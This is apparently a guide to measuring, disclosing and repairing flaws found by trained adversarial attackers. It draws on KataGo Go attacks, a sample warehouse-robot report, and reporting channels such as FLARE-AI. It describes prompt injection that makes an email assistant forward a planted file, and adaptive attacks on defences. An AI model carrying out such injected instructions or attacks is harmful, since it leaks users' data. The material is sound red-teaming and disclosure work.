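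The most convincing evidence of an exploit is that the attacker beats the target, the target beats a third player, and that player beats the attacker. Game theorists call such results *non-transitive*, and they cannot occur if skill is a single scale on which the higher-placed player tends to win. KataGo beats professionals and loses to the attacker, but one of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the attacker by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. In those games the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have changed much, because their attackers don't transfer well even between versions of KataGo.

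Those versions allow a similar test without human players. Late in its training, the passing attacker beat the newest KataGo network almost every time but won only about 22% of games against the much weaker network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. A stronger Go player would have won more often against the weaker network.

A target can also do well against excellent opponents and still be highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, the perfect strategy is to play at random, but it only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock and would lose every game to paper. Timbers and colleagues trained a poker agent by ordinary reinforcement learning and found it slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. Yet a near-perfect program won only 30% of what a best response would have won against the agent. Good results against top opponents therefore don't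 show that a target is robust.

Language-model agents have no scale of playing strength, but the first comparison still applies. The tester can send the agent ordinary emails and attacks written by the attacker model before its training. If those succeed nearly as often as the trained model's attacks, the training has added little, though the agent clearly has a problem.

### How certain is the rate?

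The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which both KataGo studies use, gives the range of true win rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For k wins in n games, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which k or fewer wins would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which k or more wins would. With no wins, the lower end is zero and the upper end solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

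If an attacker loses all of its 50 games, the upper end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval is 7.1%, so its true win rate could be about one in fourteen. The 3/N rule used earlier gives 6% because it allows the full 5% chance of error on one side. The upper end falls below 1% after about 370 games without a win, and below 0.1% after about 3,700. Similarly, an attacker that wins 20 out of 20 games could have a true win rate as low as 83%.

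Fifty games can be too few to detect an attack that wins only occasionally. Wang and colleagues tested their original attacker against KataGo after its developers had trained it on ring positions. The attacker won 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) against a version using 11 search steps a move, and none of 50 against the same network using 32. An attacker with a true win rate of 5.8% would lose 50 games in a row about one time in 20, so the evidence that the extra search made a difference is fairly weak.

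The formula applies only if the games are independent. If neither player makes random choices and every game starts from the same position, 50 games are one game repeated 50 times. Episodes are also not independent if agents can read messages left in earlier episodes, as happened at AISI. When calculating the interval, the tester should count ten attempts at the same email task as one case.

### Training seeds and fresh games

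Playing more games against one attacker measures that attacker's win rate more precisely, but doesn't show what another training run would have found. The tester should therefore report the result for every seed. Gleave and colleagues plotted the median, lowest and highest results from five seeds, then scored the best attacker over 1,000 games. The best seed gives the tightest bound on the target's weakness, while the median better indicates what an adversary with one training run could expect.

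The best seed's lead is partly luck, and the effect can be large. Suppose ten attackers all have a true win rate of exactly 50%, and the tester plays 50 games with each. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will be around 61% on average, which overstates that attacker's true win rate by 11 points. A fresh set of 1,000 games with the chosen attacker would give a result close to 50%, usually within 3 points. Picking the best checkpoint from a single run inflates the score in the same way.

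### One attempt or ten

An attack can have the same single-attempt success rate against two agents but very different success rates over ten attempts. Suppose each attempt against agent A has a 10% chance of success in every situation. If attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of situations. Agent B always fails in one situation out of ten and never in the others, so ten attempts still succeed in only 10% of situations. Agent A is vulnerable everywhere, and an adversary who keeps trying will usually succeed, while agent B's owner can look for what distinguishes the situations where it fails.

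Real agents fall between the two, as the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so the tester should report both rates. "Ten attempts" can also mean ten different texts or one text sent ten times. Because a model may answer the same input differently each time, *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each text repeatedly and calculating a separate success rate for each. A text that works three times in ten is a serious threat if a criminal can send it to thousands of people.

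*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable. An obvious example is comparing one product's single-attempt rate with another's ten-attempt rate. Rates based on different goals or different judges are just as hard to compare, and the mismatch is easier to miss.

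### When the attack fails

A result of "0%" justifies calling a system safe only if the game is small enough to calculate the best response exactly, as in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). In such a game, an exploitability of zero proves that no opponent can do better than the value of the game. In any larger system, a failed attack proves only that these attackers, with this access and this much training, did not find a weakness, though an owner who sees "0%" in a report will probably still read it as "safe".

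An attack's result can show that the attacker was weak. If ordinary opponents win 47% of games and the trained attacker wins none, a better attack exists, because the attacker could have played like an ordinary opponent. *NashDreamer* applies a similar check in its card games. An attacker should earn at least as much against the target as the target earns against itself. If it doesn't, the search missed a stronger attack.

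A lack of early successes is another warning sign. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against a chess program at different stages of its development, and the attackers beat an early version but none of the later ones. The later program was far from perfect, since it could not beat Stockfish, a conventional chess program, above level 5. The researchers think their attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Several further runs gave similar results, so adding seeds does not help when every run meets the same obstacle. A different method can help, as shown by the rise from 0% to 45% under a curriculum, described in the section on language-model agents.

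The strength of the attack also matters enormously. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* tries six ways of altering the observations of two simulated walking robots, with the same size limit for every attack on a given robot. These are the average scores of the normally trained policies:

| Attack | Hopper (one leg) | Walker2d (two legs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
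| None | 3,081 | 4,662 |
| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 |
| Aimed at lowering the target's value estimate | 2,035 | 4,584 |
| Aimed at changing the target's actions | 1,763 | 4,507 |
| Robust Sarsa | 756 | 1,062 |
| SA-RL, a trained attacker | 79 | 719 |
| PA-AD, a trained attacker | 823 | 336 |

A tester who stopped after the first three attacks on the two-legged robot would have reported a loss of 3%, but the worst attack caused a loss of 93%. Which of the two trained attackers did more damage also depended on the robot, so neither can replace the other in testing.

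Fixed attacks, written before the tester has seen the defence, are especially misleading. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares them with attacks revised after each failure against the actual defence. Several defences that had looked strong against the fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against the revised ones. In Go, the attacker that had won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo was trained further against such networks. It then won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which now used 4,096 search steps a move instead of 32.

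People may also break a system after automated attacks have failed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that skilled humans routinely did this to language models and defences. GPT-Red's results in 2026 suggest that people no longer have this advantage over the best-funded automated attackers, but few testers have anything comparable. When automated attacks find nothing, a day or two of testing by an experienced person adds little work.

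The best way to make a null result informative is to show that the same attacker can find a weakness when there is one. The tester can run the same training against an older version of the target, a copy with its filters switched off, or a copy with a planted flaw. If the attacker succeeds there but fails against the real target, the failure is some evidence that the real target is harder to attack. If it fails against both, the tester has learned only about the attacker. A convincing null result also requires access at least as good as a realistic adversary's, several methods and seeds, and training that continued until the results stopped improving. Even then, progress can resume after a long plateau, as it did with KataGo.

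### The figures to report

The table below lists what should accompany any result, whether or not the attack succeeded. The sample entries continue the invented case of the email assistant and describe an attack that failed. A new version of the assistant would need a new test.

| Figure | Sample entry |
| --- | --- |
| Target | Build 4.2, with file hash; all filters on |
| Access | Black-box: the attacker writes the email body and sees the reply |
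| Definition of success | The planted file arrives at the test address |
| Methods and seeds | GRPO, trained directly against the target; three seeds |
| Training budget | 40,000 emails and 30 GPU-hours per seed; the supplier does not publish the target's training compute |
| Success in one attempt | 0 of 2,000 fresh emails for each seed |
| Success within ten attempts | 0 of 200 cases for each seed |
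| 95% interval | 0% to 1.8% of cases, for each attacker |
| Ordinary comparison | Attacks by the untrained model: 0 of 200 cases |
| Check on the attacker | The same training against a copy with its filters off: 128 of 200 cases (64%) |
| Human attempt | One experienced tester, two days, no success |
| Not tried | A curriculum of weaker models; access to the model's weights; attachments and images |

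## Reporting the flaw to the system's owner

After finishing the measurements, the tester has to send them to someone who can change the system. In an authorised test, that person is the contact in the agreement. The right contact is less obvious when another company supplied the faulty part, several products share the flaw, or the tester had no agreement, for instance because anyone can download the program.

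### Whom to contact, and in what order

The tester should tell the owner first, because the owner can restrict the system or switch it off while others look for the cause. If somebody could get hurt in the meantime, the tester should phone the owner. A tester who has no agreement with the owner should use the owner's disclosure address or bounty programme and keep the details off public pages. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), staff reporting flaws in other organisations' software prefer to write to a security address or use GitHub's private reporting, and they avoid public issue trackers.

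If the underlying model is part of the cause, the tester should report the flaw to its developer next. The tester can check this by running the same attack on the model with plain instructions and without the owner's filters. Suppose hidden text makes an email assistant forward a file in 30% of attempts, and the bare model, with the same mailbox tools, does so in 28%. The owner's instructions and filters then give almost no protection, and other products built on that model may have the same problem. If the bare model almost never forwards the file, the cause is more likely the owner's set-up. An agreement may require the tester to keep findings confidential, so it should specify in advance whether the tester may inform suppliers.

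A coordinating body can help when the owner does not answer or when several companies have to act together. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts reports about any company's software, including AI-related systems, and helps researchers and vendors manage the disclosure.

### Which channels accept behavioural flaws

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve channels for reporting AI flaws. These eight are the most relevant to a security researcher:

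| Channel | Systems | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI bounty programme | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through the bounty company Bugcrowd | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 |
| OpenAI's content report form | Its own | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 |
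| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Any | All incidents | 15 | 53 |
| AVID, a public database of AI failures | Any | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 |

An *incident* here is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that could lead to one. Hidden text that makes an assistant leak files is clearly a vulnerability, so the developers' bounty programmes are a sensible place to report it. A Go program's blunder has caused no leak or harm, so it fits best under "hazard", which none of the developers' own forms in the table covers.

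Bounty programmes can exclude some kinds of security flaw. Google's accepts only three of the four kinds of prompt attack it distinguishes. Anthropic has also run an invitation-only bounty for flaws in its models' safety. None of the twelve channels belongs to a maker of robots or vehicles, so a tester who finds a flaw in such a machine has to look for the manufacturer's security or product-safety contact.

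The researchers read these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and a programme can change its scope at any time. A tester should check the current scope on the day of submission and save a copy. If the scope is unclear, a short enquiry without technical details is safer than sending a working attack to the wrong inbox. A flaw rejected as out of scope may still be serious, and the tester can still take it to the owner's engineers or a coordinating body.

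### The proposal for standard reports

In March 2025, 34 researchers and lawyers proposed a common system for such reports. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, recommend three practices from software security:

- Testers submit standard flaw reports.
- Developers run disclosure programmes, which should also deal with flaws that affect many systems.
- Developers protect good-faith testers with safe harbours.

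In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise what a report should contain. The tester identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's outputs, the tester should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. This frequency matters most for adversarial testing, because a single recorded failure could be a fluke.

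They argue that a plain email address is not enough to receive such reports. A proper reporting interface would let a tester stay anonymous and still answer questions while the company reproduces and repairs the flaw. They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone it concerns, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay.

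The safe-harbour recommendation has made visible progress with HackerOne's text of January 2026. The coordination centre was still an idea when Myers reported, in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, that the team was discussing a pilot with partners. Cohen and Sherrets endorsed the whole proposal in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, but they are two of the proposal's 34 authors, so their endorsement is weak evidence that the industry has accepted it.

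### FLARE-AI: the proposal as a working form

FLARE-AI is an open-source web form for filing standard flaw reports. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive the reports wanted detail, so the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It shows only the questions that apply to the case.

The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the reporter stops the normal report and goes to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the material can be a crime even when it is evidence. The first two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. A weakness that a tester found on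 an isolated copy, and that an attacker could exploit, would presumably be a vulnerability.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues list these core fields:

| Field | What the reporter enters |
| --- | --- |
| Reporter | An identifier; contact details are optional |
| System | The product and model, with the version if known |
| Classification | The answers that determine the type of report |
| Description | What went wrong |
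| Impact | The kinds of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic |
| Time | When the problem occurred or the reporter found it |

Optional fields cover the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, supporting files, the people affected, the policies violated, and whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to. Recipients need that last answer to judge how urgently to act, but only two of the twelve existing channels included the question. Developers also wanted to know how the reporter had accessed the model, because the same model can behave differently on a website, through an API and inside another company's product.

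The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server. The form is also designed to send one report to many developers and databases at once, but *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described the site at launch as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. For now, a tester can use it to prepare a report but should also send the report directly to the owner.

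### What a report on a trained attacker needs besides

FLARE-AI has no dedicated fields for the attacker's training budget, random seeds or permitted moves. The tester can put these in an attached file, along with the figures from the measurement table in the previous section. The owner also needs several things that the table does not cover.

The *environment version* includes the simulator, its settings and any map or test data. If the owner runs the attack in a different version and it fails, the owner can't tell whether the target has improved or the different environment caused the failure. For a hosted service, the tester should record the exact time of each episode, because the owner may update the service without changing its visible name. The owner can use the times to find the matching logs.

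*Replayable episodes* should include both a recording of the two sides' actions, which shows what happened, and the attacker itself with its seeds, which lets the owner produce new failures. A container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, saves the owner days of setup. OpenAI's disclosure policy recommends including one where feasible.

The report should describe the *induced mistake* in plain words, including what the target should have done. An engineer can't tell where to look from "The attacker achieves a 29% success rate". A pair of nearly identical cases, one that triggers the mistake and one that does not, is especially helpful. The ring-breaking test on KataGo, described earlier, is one example. In the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, adds that the misjudgement disappeared even when the inner group was still surrounded.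 This rules out the simpler explanation that KataGo misjudged every surrounded group.

Before sending the report, the tester should ask a colleague to reproduce the failure from the report alone. At OpenAI, a security engineer who did not find the flaw must review each report, including reports of flaws found by an automated system.

### A sample report

In this invented case, a company has asked a researcher to test a 300-kilogram robot that carries goods around a warehouse. The researcher trained an adversarial agent to drive another cart in the same aisles.

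| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Summary | Another cart can make the robot reverse onto a pedestrian walkway without slowing down |
| Target | Navigation policy 3.1, file hash attached; all safety filters on |
| Environment | Simulator build 12 with the map of Site B; settings file attached |
| Access | Black-box: the attacker sees both vehicles' positions and steers one cart |
| Constraints | The cart obeys the 1.5 m/s site limit, stays at least 1 metre from the robot and uses only open aisles |
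| What happens | The cart edges out of a side aisle and withdraws, three or four times. The robot backs away each time and finally crosses the walkway |
| Expected behaviour | Stop before the walkway and check that it is clear |
| Closest harmless case | If the cart edges out only once, the robot stops correctly (episodes 7a and 7b) |
| Success rate | 290 avoidable failures in 1,000 fresh episodes: 29%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 32% |
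| Excluded | 22 more failures that a cautious substitute controller could not avoid either |
| Ordinary comparison | 4 failures in 1,000 episodes with recorded warehouse traffic |
| Attacker's training | Five seeds, 20 million steps and 60 processor-hours each; success rates from 2% to 29%, median 17% |
| Without the trained attacker | A person who had read this description caused the failure in 6 of 20 simulated attempts |
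| On the real robot | 3 failures in 10 runs at half speed, with a dummy on the walkway and an operator at the emergency stop |
| Likely harm | The robot could knock down or crush a pedestrian; anyone who drives a cart on the site could cause this |
| Interim measure | Limit reversing to 0.3 m/s and require a full stop before the walkway |
| Suggested retest | Run this attacker on the repaired version, then train five new ones with the same budget; check that normal deliveries still work |
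| Attached | 20 recorded episodes with seeds, and the attacker in encrypted form |
| Disclosure | Nobody else informed; the tester asks permission to tell the supplier of the navigation software |

An owner who reads only the summary, the likely harm and the interim measure can act the same day. The engineers need the rest.

### Why a software severity score fits poorly

Security teams usually rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The scorer considers how an attacker reaches the system, what privileges the attack requires and whether it depends on a user doing something. The scorer then rates the damage to *confidentiality* (does secret data leak?), *integrity* (can the attacker alter data?) and *availability* (does the system stop working?).

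The warehouse robot's flaw could crush somebody's foot, but it leaks no data, changes no files and doesn't stop the robot from running. Version 3.1 of the scoring system gives a zero to any flaw that has no effect on its three damage ratings, and scorers might disagree about whether the robot's movements count as integrity. Version 4.0 lets the scorer flag a danger to human safety, but it still has no entry for the success rate, because a conventional exploit normally works whenever its conditions are met. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues make the related point that learned models have no clear boundary between an exploited and a non-exploited state.

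FLARE-AI avoids part of the problem by rating harm to individuals and harm to society separately, since a subtle error may hardly matter to one user but matter a great deal across millions. But its ratings are still words. The paper's sample report, about the theft of part of a language model's weights, rates severity as "high" and prevalence as "uncommon". One reader could take "uncommon" to mean one case in ten, and another could take it to mean one in a million.

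It is clearer to state three things separately. For the robot, they would read:

- **Repeatability:** 29% of encounters in simulation, and 3 of 10 runs on the real machine.
- **Cost to the attacker:** 300 processor-hours to discover; a cart and a little practice to carry out.
- **Consequence:** possible serious injury to a pedestrian.

The report should include both the effort needed to discover the attack and the effort needed to carry it out, because the two can differ enormously. The ring attack on KataGo took over 2,000 processor-days to discover, but a strong amateur can now carry it out from memory.

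None of the three statements can replace the others. A malicious email that works once in 1,000 attempts will succeed about 100 times if a criminal sends it to 100,000 mailboxes. A manoeuvre that fools a robot nine times in ten will succeed only about nine times a year if an intruder can get near the robot ten times a year. The email leads to more successful attacks, but the manoeuvre could be the more urgent problem if each success injures someone. An owner that needs a single ranking can combine the three statements with what it knows about how many people could try the attack.

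### How the KataGo flaws reached the developer

Wang and colleagues published the first version of their paper in November 2022, when they had only the passing attack. A commenter in the discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, who followed the chat server where the developer and other programmers talk, reported that the developer was untroubled at first. He reportedly thought that the error arose only in artificial situations and that a little search almost completely fixed it. One of the researchers replied in the same discussion that the exploit was real and that early results were promising for attacks that did not rely on the scoring rules. The two sides disagreed mainly about how serious the flaw was.

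The ring attack was harder to dismiss. In mid-December 2022 the KataGo project changed its training to include ring positions. Wang and colleagues gave Wu game records for this training, and he independently confirmed both flaws. Wang's team also published their code with instructions for running it, posted many games on a website and offered researchers more records on request.

The paper gives no dates for these contacts and does not say whether Wu heard of either flaw before the public did. It does say that the KataGo team first attempted a defence after an earlier version of the paper had appeared. Publishing before that attempt did little damage here, because the worst result of an attack is a lost game. The cooperation afterwards is a better model for other tests than the order of events. Wu received usable examples, reproduced the failures himself and then discussed the likely cause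 in public.

### Timing when the repair means retraining

With ordinary software, researchers often give the vendor about 90 days to release a patch before they publish. Retraining has no equally clear end point. Two months after KataGo began training on ring positions, Wu reported that its judgement of many of them had changed dramatically but was still improving from one network to the next. Some cases seemed harder to learn than others. The flaw was still there a year after the change. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a newly trained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when that network used 4,096 search steps a move.

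A tester who promises to wait until the flaw has gone may therefore never publish. A better condition for publication is an *interim measure*, a restriction that makes the failure harmless while training continues. For the warehouse robot, the speed limit might take a week to install and test. The tester and owner could then agree to publish a summary after 90 days, whether or not the retraining has succeeded, and to hold back the details of the attack for longer if a retest still finds the flaw. If no interim measure exists and people could get hurt, a longer delay is easier to justify, but the owner should explain why the system has to stay in use.

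OpenAI's policy for flaws in other organisations' software sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if someone is already exploiting the flaw, if the vendor does not respond or act with reasonable diligence, or if the law or the public interest requires it. These exceptions are sensible, but the policy leaves each decision to OpenAI and allows it to depart from its own rules. An independent tester has less influence over a vendor than OpenAI does, so a written publication date, with agreed grounds for extending it, protects both sides better.

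### When several vendors have the same flaw

Other programs can share a flaw even when the attacker rarely beats them. The attacker trained against KataGo won only a small share of its games against other programs, but when Wu gave particular ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, all three badly misjudged them, just as KataGo did.

A tester can repeat this check with little work. The tester presents each product with the situation that triggered the flaw and looks at its response, without training a new attacker each time. For a language-model agent, this could be the same planted text in the same invented mailbox. The tester needs each owner's permission or a copy of the product that they may use. A correct response does not show that the product is free of the flaw, since a slightly different text might work.

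Testers cannot assume that the first vendor they notify will warn its competitors. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with one another. Testers therefore have to notify the other vendors themselves, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

If several vendors' products share the flaw, the tester should tell them all on the same day, and they should agree on one publication date. Otherwise, attackers can use the first public repair to find the flaw in the other products, especially if the repair is to an open-source project, where anyone can inspect a change to the training data. If one vendor needs much longer than the others, CERT/CC or a similar body can negotiate a date so the tester doesn't have to judge between competitors. The tester should also remove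 anything from the shared report that identifies the first owner's customers or private set-up.

### Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act require a report?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for products that contain software. It requires manufacturers to have a process for handling vulnerability reports, but they must notify the authorities only of severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. This duty, set out in Article 14, applies from 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem.

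A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An authorised test on an isolated copy does not meet that condition, so the tester's report should not by itself trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. If the manufacturer then searches its customers' logs and finds that someone has been using the same attack, the duty to report could apply. That duty falls on the manufacturer, not the tester.

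It is less certain whether a purely behavioural flaw is a "vulnerability" under the Act. The definition covers a weakness that a *cyber threat* can exploit. Hidden instructions in an email fit easily, but lawyers could argue over whether a cart driven oddly in front of a robot does. Manufacturers should get legal advice before relying on either reading. Submitting a FLARE-AI form does not settle the matter, because the form is designed to help researchers and vendors coordinate and does not prepare filings for regulators.

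### Should the tester release the attacker?

Releasing the attacker, or the code that trains it, lets other people check the result. If they can't reproduce a published success rate, they have to trust the tester, who may have an interest in a dramatic result. After Wang and colleagues published, many members of the computer Go community confirmed the ring weakness themselves. Other developers, including ones the tester didn't know about, can also use a released attacker to test their own products.

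The argument against releasing a trained attacker is that it is a working exploit that could be used against systems whose owners haven't repaired them. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, to keep its capabilities from criminals, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company will not release it. A single repair would not make GPT-Red harmless because it can write new attacks for products it has never seen, whereas the KataGo attacker can do little except win at Go.

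How much protection comes from withholding an attacker's weights depends partly on the cost of training a replacement. The passing attack on KataGo took 20.4 processor-days to train, and the ring attack took 2,223. At an assumed price of one dollar per processor-hour, training them again would cost about $490 and $53,000. If the training code is public, withholding the passing attacker's weights would hardly delay anyone. GPT-Red needed computing power on the scale of OpenAI's largest training runs of its kind, so withholding its weights denies most criminals an attacker they could not afford to train.

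Keeping the weights secret also achieves little if the public description is enough for someone to carry out the attack. In the warehouse example, a person caused the failure in 6 of 20 attempts after reading one sentence about the cart's movements. The tester would have to leave that sentence out of the public summary until the interim measure is in place at every affected site.

Without releasing the attacker publicly, the tester can still publish the measurements and the code that calculates them, give the attacker to the owner and affected suppliers, and let an independent laboratory repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing a hash of the attacker's file with the results would let the tester prove later that the file had not been swapped for a better attacker. This limited release is the better starting point for a system that can injure people or leak private data,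 and the tester can reconsider once a retest shows that the repair works. Full release does much more good than harm when the system only plays a board game.

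## Repairing the system and testing it again

An owner who has reproduced a flaw can use any of the five repairs below. Researchers have tried four of them on Go programs, so most of the evidence about how well the repairs work comes from Go.

| Repair | What it can fix | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hard-coded rule about the policy's actions | One mistake that the owner can define exactly | Other mistakes, and cases where the forbidden action was right |
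| Training on recorded attack positions | The recorded attack and close variants | Variants unlike the recordings |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | The attacks found during the rounds | Attacks that no round produced |
| A different network design | Errors caused by the old design | Errors caused by the training method or data |
| Limits outside the policy | Some of the harm, whatever mistake causes it | The mistake itself, and any harm the limits allow |

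### Rules and outside limits

The rule that stopped the passing attack lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside its own secure territory, which a short program can check. Wang and colleagues tested whether the rule weakened KataGo by playing the patched version against the original. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 search steps per move. Two equally strong players would produce a result as uneven as either of these less than 2% of the time, so the rule probably makes KataGo slightly weaker.

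Nobody has found a comparable rule for the ring attack. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, KataGo's developer explains that many factors can decide a race between surrounded groups, including the liberties the two sides share, the sizes of their eyes (the empty points they enclose), and sometimes the state of a third or fourth group. A rule that covered every combination would have to handle this part of Go better than KataGo does.

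The owner can set limits outside the policy without understanding the mistake. If the email assistant can send files only to addresses its user has approved, hidden text cannot make it send the planted file to a stranger, even if the text uses a method nobody has seen before. The same text might still make it delete a meeting or send the wrong file to an approved address. Similarly, with the speed limit, the warehouse robot still backs onto the walkway, but more slowly. Go has no equivalent limit, because the only harm is losing the game.

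Letting a program that plans ahead search more before each move also helps, but it has not been enough to protect KataGo (results below).

### Training KataGo on ring positions

From mid-December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions where a ring attack was already under way. KataGo learned from the results of these games, while the other games preserved its ordinary strength. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more ring positions that KataGo misjudged.

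The repair stopped the attacker that prompted it until Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further, as described in the section on measurement. The retrained attacker won 7 of 40 games even when KataGo used 100,000 search steps a move. It still used a ring, built slightly differently.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested later networks. The table lists their results after the earlier ones. "Added training" is the computing time each attacker needed beyond its starting point, in days on one V100 processor.

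| KataGo network | Attacker | Added training | KataGo's search steps | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Original ring attacker | None | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | The same, trained further | 1,155 days | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attacker | 1,697 days | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring attacker, trained further | 1,098 days | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | The gift attacker, unchanged | None | 512 | 0% |
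| May 2024 | The December ring attacker, unchanged | None | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Another ring attacker, trained further | 293 days | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | The same | 293 days | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, the attacker sets up an exchange in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. Go's *superko* rule, which forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life, which badly damages KataGo's position. The attack works even though KataGo trained with this rule and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. A person would avoid the problem by not offering the stones. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

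After the researchers disclosed the gift attack, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The ring training therefore probably did not create the weakness, which had gone unnoticed while people focused on rings.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. But training the ring attacker from 2023 for 293 more days produced one that won most of its games. Its rings were larger and more elongated. A person can defend against all these variants by capturing the small group inside the ring in time, but KataGo apparently has to learn each family of shapes separately.

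The training does seem to have stopped some versions of the attack from working. The ring attacker trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original attacker's shapes varied. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because fewer variants still worked.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to anticipate new attacks. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the frozen attacker until its win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the frozen defender.

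A defender that trains only against a strange opponent may forget how to play a normal one. To prevent this, 82% of the defender's games were self-play and 18% were against the attacker. KataGo learns only from its own moves, and in self-play it makes the moves for both sides, so a self-play game supplies twice as much data about moves. The attacker's games therefore supplied

18 / (18 + 2 × 82) ≈ 10%

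of that data, over 100 times the share of games that KataGo's own project first gave to ring positions.

With 256 search steps a move, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it trained on. With at least 16 steps, it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against the ninth defender when the defender used 65,536 steps.

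The researchers then trained a new attacker that had not played any of the intermediate defenders. It started from a version of the original attacker saved before that attacker had learned to build rings. The new attacker won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 search steps, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. It also rediscovered the ring. According to the project page *Iterated adversarial training*, it first induces the defender to form "bamboo joints", pairs of stones that are normally well connected, which become part of a large ring. The defender eventually fills in its own last liberty, a mistake that a person could easily avoid.

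The new attacker took 1,401 V100-days to train, which is 5% of the defender's total compute but about a fifth of the compute used for the repair. Most of the defender's compute went into learning ordinary Go. The nine rounds of repair raised its total from 21,681 to 28,296 V100-days, an increase of about 6,600 that includes the attackers it trained against.

The final defender did much better when it searched more. At 4,096 steps the new attacker won only 4% of games, and further training did not help. But the ninth attacker won 59% at the same setting, so the low figure is due more to the new attacker's weakness than to the defender's strength.

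The intermediate rounds were falsely reassuring too. The fifth, sixth and eighth defenders seemed hard to beat because the attackers trained against them made little progress. The ninth attacker later beat all three, even when they searched deeply. An owner who had stopped after the eighth round could easily have declared the system repaired.

The defender, the retrained KataGo mentioned earlier, also became worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original network. Tseng and colleagues had accepted this risk because robustness was their priority, but the owner of a commercial product might not.

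More rounds might help, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. The researchers therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute. They also mention training with a population of different strategies instead of self-play, which might discover and remove such weaknesses automatically. They did not test either idea.

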